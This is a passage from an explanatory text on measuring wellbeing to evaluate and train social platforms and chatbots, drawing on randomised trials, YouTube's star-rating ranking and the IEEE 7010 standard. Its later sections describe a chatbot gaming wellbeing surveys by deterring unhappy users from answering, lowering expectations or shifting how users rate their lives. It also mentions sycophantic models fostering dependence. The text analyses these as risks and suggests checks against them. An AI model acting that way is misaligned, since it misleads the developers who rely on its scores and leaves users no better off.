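| Less depressed | +0.039 | +0.026 |
| Less anxious | +0.028 | +0.024 |
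| Minutes a day on the platform | −37 | −20 |
| Minutes a day on all phone apps | −9 | No clear change |

The first four rows are in standard deviations. The Facebook effect is small but clear. It would move a typical user from the 50th to the 52.4th percentile of emotional state, and is 22% as large as the average effect of psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy. The evidence for Instagram is weaker, because the result wasn't significant after the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes in the trial. The largest improvement was among women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram (0.111), though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

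As the last two rows show, people mostly replaced the platform with other apps. The trial therefore mainly compares Instagram with apps such as TikTok and YouTube, not with time offline. A machine estimate of how quitting Instagram affects someone's welfare would need to account for what they do instead. Fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the trial, so the results may not apply to typical users.

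### What users would accept and how they felt

Everyone in the larger trial had agreed to leave Facebook for $25 a week, so five more weeks of access were worth at most $125 to them. But about 90% of the control group used Facebook on any given day once their paid week was over, which suggests that they did value access. The wellbeing reports suggest that people nevertheless felt slightly better without it. In Kahneman and colleagues' terms, access had positive decision utility and slightly negative experienced utility.

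The two standards can lead to opposite conclusions about the same product. Suppose that leaving Facebook improves life satisfaction by as much as it improved mood, 0.06 standard deviations, or about 0.12 points. This is a guess, since the trial asked only about mood. Over five weeks, the gain would be 0.012 WELLBYs per person, worth about £150 at the Treasury's price. An economist who relied on users' choices would count five weeks of Facebook as a benefit of up to $125 per user, while one who relied on this estimate would count it as a loss of about £150.

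One explanation for the gap is that people misjudge how they would feel without Facebook. The 2018 experiment supports this, because people who had spent four weeks away valued Facebook less afterwards and used it much less. Some of the gap may also reflect benefits that mood questions don't measure, such as knowing the news. Each person in these trials left while their friends stayed, so the results don't show what would happen if everyone left together.

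Allcott and colleagues also estimated the effects without using their experiment, by comparing heavier with lighter users and the same people at different times, as hundreds of earlier papers had done. These estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions, and some had the wrong sign. A welfare estimator trained on ordinary surveys of social media use and happiness could therefore rate a harmful habit as good for people, or a beneficial one as harmful.

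### Trials of chatbots

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI with 981 people. Participants were supposed to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as compulsive use.

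On average, people ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, those with a voice version were a little less lonely and less dependent on it than those with text. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier than those who had open-ended ones, but less dependent on the chatbot.

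Comparing people with equal use weakens the experiment, because the assignment changed how much people used the chatbot. The text groups averaged 4.4 minutes a day and the expressive voice groups 6.2. Someone who spends six minutes a day typing to a chatbot may be keener on it, or lonelier, than someone who spends six minutes talking to it.

The most alarming result was that people who used the chatbot more each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. Heavy use might cause loneliness, but people whose month was going badly might also have talked to the chatbot more. Fang and colleagues didn't randomise how long people used it, so the trial can't separate these explanations.

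*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a British trial of 2,302 people that measured wellbeing directly. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked about wellbeing immediately after the conversation and again two weeks later. The paper reports no significant lasting improvement from the advice compared with casual conversation, so a developer who took following the advice as proof that it helped would have been misled.

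The comparison group matters as much for chatbots as for Instagram. In experiments reviewed in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another study, texting an AI companion every day helped less than texting a randomly assigned person. A six-week study found that a wellness chatbot improved students' wellbeing, but the comparison group was students who didn't get the app.

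Ratings can also change because people get used to a system. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations or had survey information about the user, and others had neither. Repeated use affected how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed more than personalisation did. If a company had added personalisation and compared ratings from the start and end of the week, it would have credited the feature with changes that would mostly have happened without it.

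### Ranking videos by predicted survey answers

All these trials use reports to judge an existing system. A platform can also build reports into the system by surveying a small share of users about items they have just seen, training a model to predict the answers, and using the predictions to decide what to show everyone.

YouTube has publicly described a system of this kind. It asks some viewers to rate a video they watched from one to five stars, and counts time spent on videos they rate four or five stars as "valued watchtime". A model trained on the answers predicts how other viewers would have rated what they watched. YouTube keeps some answers out of the training data to check the model's predictions.

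In a simple version, the platform could rank videos by

score = expected minutes watched × predicted chance of four or five stars

Suppose a viewer would probably watch a celebrity feud for nine minutes and a cooking lesson for six. Ranking by time alone puts the feud first. If the chance of a high rating is 20% for the feud and 70% for the lesson, multiplying time by that chance gives scores of 1.8 and 4.2, which puts the lesson first.

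This is anchoring in practice. Viewers rate videos they have watched themselves, which avoids the guesswork in Mazeika and colleagues' pleasantness labels. But the anchor is satisfaction with a single video, and someone could give four stars to each of 30 videos and still regret staying up to watch them all.

Platforms have a practical reason to ask users about individual items instead of their lives as a whole. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, a trial needs about 16/d² people in each group. For the Facebook effect of 0.06, that is around 4,400. If the effect builds up evenly over the 1,295 minutes that people would have spent on Facebook in those five weeks, one minute contributes about 0.00005 standard deviations, and detecting it would take more than seven billion people in each group.

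van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024), in *Positive AI*, describe a related problem, which is that wellbeing changes slowly while companies update their systems quickly. By the time a survey shows that people are less satisfied with their lives, the platform may have changed its ranking many times. A workable compromise would be to rank items by predicted satisfaction, and to run a large trial every year or so to see whether people with the new ranking are any better off than people who kept the old one.

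### Chatbots trained on what happens later

Developers usually train chatbots on even quicker judgments than star ratings. Raters pick which of two replies they prefer, and training makes similar replies more likely. *Position* argues that this works for writing code but encourages flattery when people ask about their lives. OpenAI has withdrawn updates that made its models too flattering. In research the paper cites, sycophantic models made people more dependent on them and less willing to help others.

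The paper proposes an opt-in wellbeing mode in which users could choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge who carries out requests, a collaborator who thinks along with them or a coach who challenges them. To measure wellbeing, it suggests established questionnaires, including the Satisfaction With Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, which covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Developers would combine these with questions about the specific issue, such as whether the user regrets a decision.

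The questions about the decision will probably be more useful for training. In a trial of 2,302 people, 20 minutes of advice had no detectable lasting effect on wellbeing, so one user's life satisfaction two weeks later is almost no evidence of whether one conversation was any good. *Position* recommends the established questionnaires for evaluating whole studies, where the noise averages out.

A further difficulty is that one answer arrives weeks after a conversation with perhaps 20 replies, and the developer has to work out which replies deserve the credit. One solution in the paper is to train a second model to predict the eventual outcome from the conversation so far. If V(t) is its prediction after reply t, the developer can reward each reply by

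reward for reply t = V(t) − V(t − 1)

Suppose the second model predicts that a user will later rate their decision at 5 out of 10. The prediction rises to 6 after the chatbot's first reply and falls to 4 after the second, so the replies receive rewards of +1 and −2. If the user then answers 7, the developer adds a final reward of 7 − 4 = 3. The total is 2, which is the user's answer minus the first prediction. The chatbot therefore can't increase its total reward by pushing the prediction up and down. But if the follow-up question is a poor measure of wellbeing, this method only trains the chatbot more efficiently on the wrong target.

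The paper also considers the objections that follow-up surveys can be noisy, biased and intrusive, and that a chatbot that pursues its users' wellbeing might become paternalistic. In response, it argues that companies already optimise for engagement, which affects people's lives without anyone checking how. It recommends that data collection be minimal and voluntary, and that users be able to overrule the chatbot. These safeguards address paternalism better than bias, since people who volunteer for follow-ups may not be typical users.

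### A standard for assessing wellbeing

A company that wants to measure its effect on wellbeing doesn't have to invent a procedure. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers that also writes technical standards, published one for AI in 2020. It is a "recommended practice", which is stronger than a guide but weaker than a full standard, and companies follow it voluntarily. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), in *IEEE 7010*, who helped to write it, describe five activities:

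1. Analyse who the system might affect, and interview users and others.
2. Choose indicators of wellbeing from twelve domains, including affect, life satisfaction, health, work and community.
3. Collect data before people use the system and repeatedly afterwards, both from them and from similar people who don't use it.
4. Analyse the data and improve the system.
5. Repeat the process.

Including people who don't use the system is a strength, because a self-driving car can affect pedestrians as much as passengers. The comparison in the third step is weak because users and similar non-users still differ in ways nobody has measured. Allcott and colleagues found that such comparisons can get even the direction of an effect wrong. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to trace changes to a particular product. Companies that already test new features on random samples of users could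 add wellbeing questions to those tests.

### Better reports without better lives

Users' reported wellbeing can become a less reliable guide to their welfare once a system is rewarded for high reports, because the system may raise the reports without improving users' lives. This doesn't require any intention to deceive, since training reinforces whatever went with high answers.

A chatbot could raise its users' average reported wellbeing by changing who answers the survey. Suppose 600 of its 1,000 users rate their lives at 7 and the other 400 at 4, so the true average is 5.8. If half of each group answers, the survey average is also 5.8. If the chatbot starts to annoy or bore its unhappy users, so that only 20% of them answer while half of the happier users still do, the survey average rises to 6.4 even though nobody's life has improved. That increase is about five times the 0.12 points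 in the Facebook calculation.

Nonresponse is often large enough to bias the results. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI, but only 37% answered again about a year later. The paper adjusts its results with a statistical model of who responded again, but such a model can fail to account for why people dropped out.

A system could also change what people expect. In gambling experiments by Rutledge and colleagues, the same win made people happier when they had expected less. A chatbot that told users how badly things usually turn out for people like them might get better ratings for mediocre advice. This case is less clear than the others because someone who expects less may really feel better. But that person may also stop trying to leave a bad job.

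Finally, a system could change how people use the scale. A chatbot that talks to someone about their life every day has many chances to suggest that a life they would previously have rated a 6 is an 8. Therapy can have the same effect, but therapists aren't usually paid according to their clients' ratings.

How much damage this does depends on how much versions of the system differ in their real effects, compared with how much they differ in distortion. Suppose a company tests many versions, and each reported gain is the real gain plus an unrelated distortion. If both follow bell curves, the share of a reported gain that the company should expect to be real is

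real share = var(real gain) / (var(real gain) + var(distortion))

If the standard deviation is 0.05 for real gains and 0.10 for distortions, the share is 0.0025/0.0125, or 20%. A version with a reported gain of 0.20 would really improve wellbeing by about 0.04. The company would still choose better than at random, but it would greatly overestimate its success.

### Keeping the measurement honest

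Averaging several measures helps if their distortions are unrelated. If real differences in wellbeing account for 20% of the variance in each measure, they account for 50% in the average of four, because averaging cuts the variance from distortion to a quarter. A company might combine life satisfaction with momentary mood, regret about specific decisions and ratings by a friend. It would gain much less from four questionnaires completed by the user after the same conversation, since a chatbot that makes someone give higher scores in general would raise all four.

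Delaying the survey removes the effects of a good mood that fades soon after the conversation. Even a two-minute delay made a large difference in Levine and colleagues' experiment with the article about a child's death. But fewer people answer after longer delays. Longer delays also do little when people use a chatbot daily, because it can still influence them on the morning of the survey.

The most informative check is a measure other than star ratings, such as mood at random moments of the day, that the company never uses for training or for choosing between versions. If star ratings rise for a year and mood doesn't, the company should suspect that it has improved only the ratings. YouTube's method of holding back some answers shows only whether the model predicts star ratings correctly, and the model could predict them perfectly while the ratings drifted away from what is good for viewers.

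The Facebook and Instagram trial is a good model for such a check. An outside research organisation ran the surveys before and after, and Meta couldn't block publication. People in the $150 group were about two percentage points more likely to finish the last survey, so the researchers also calculated a worst case by removing the surplus respondents from that group, assuming they were the happiest people in it. The improvement in emotional state after leaving Facebook remained above zero even then.
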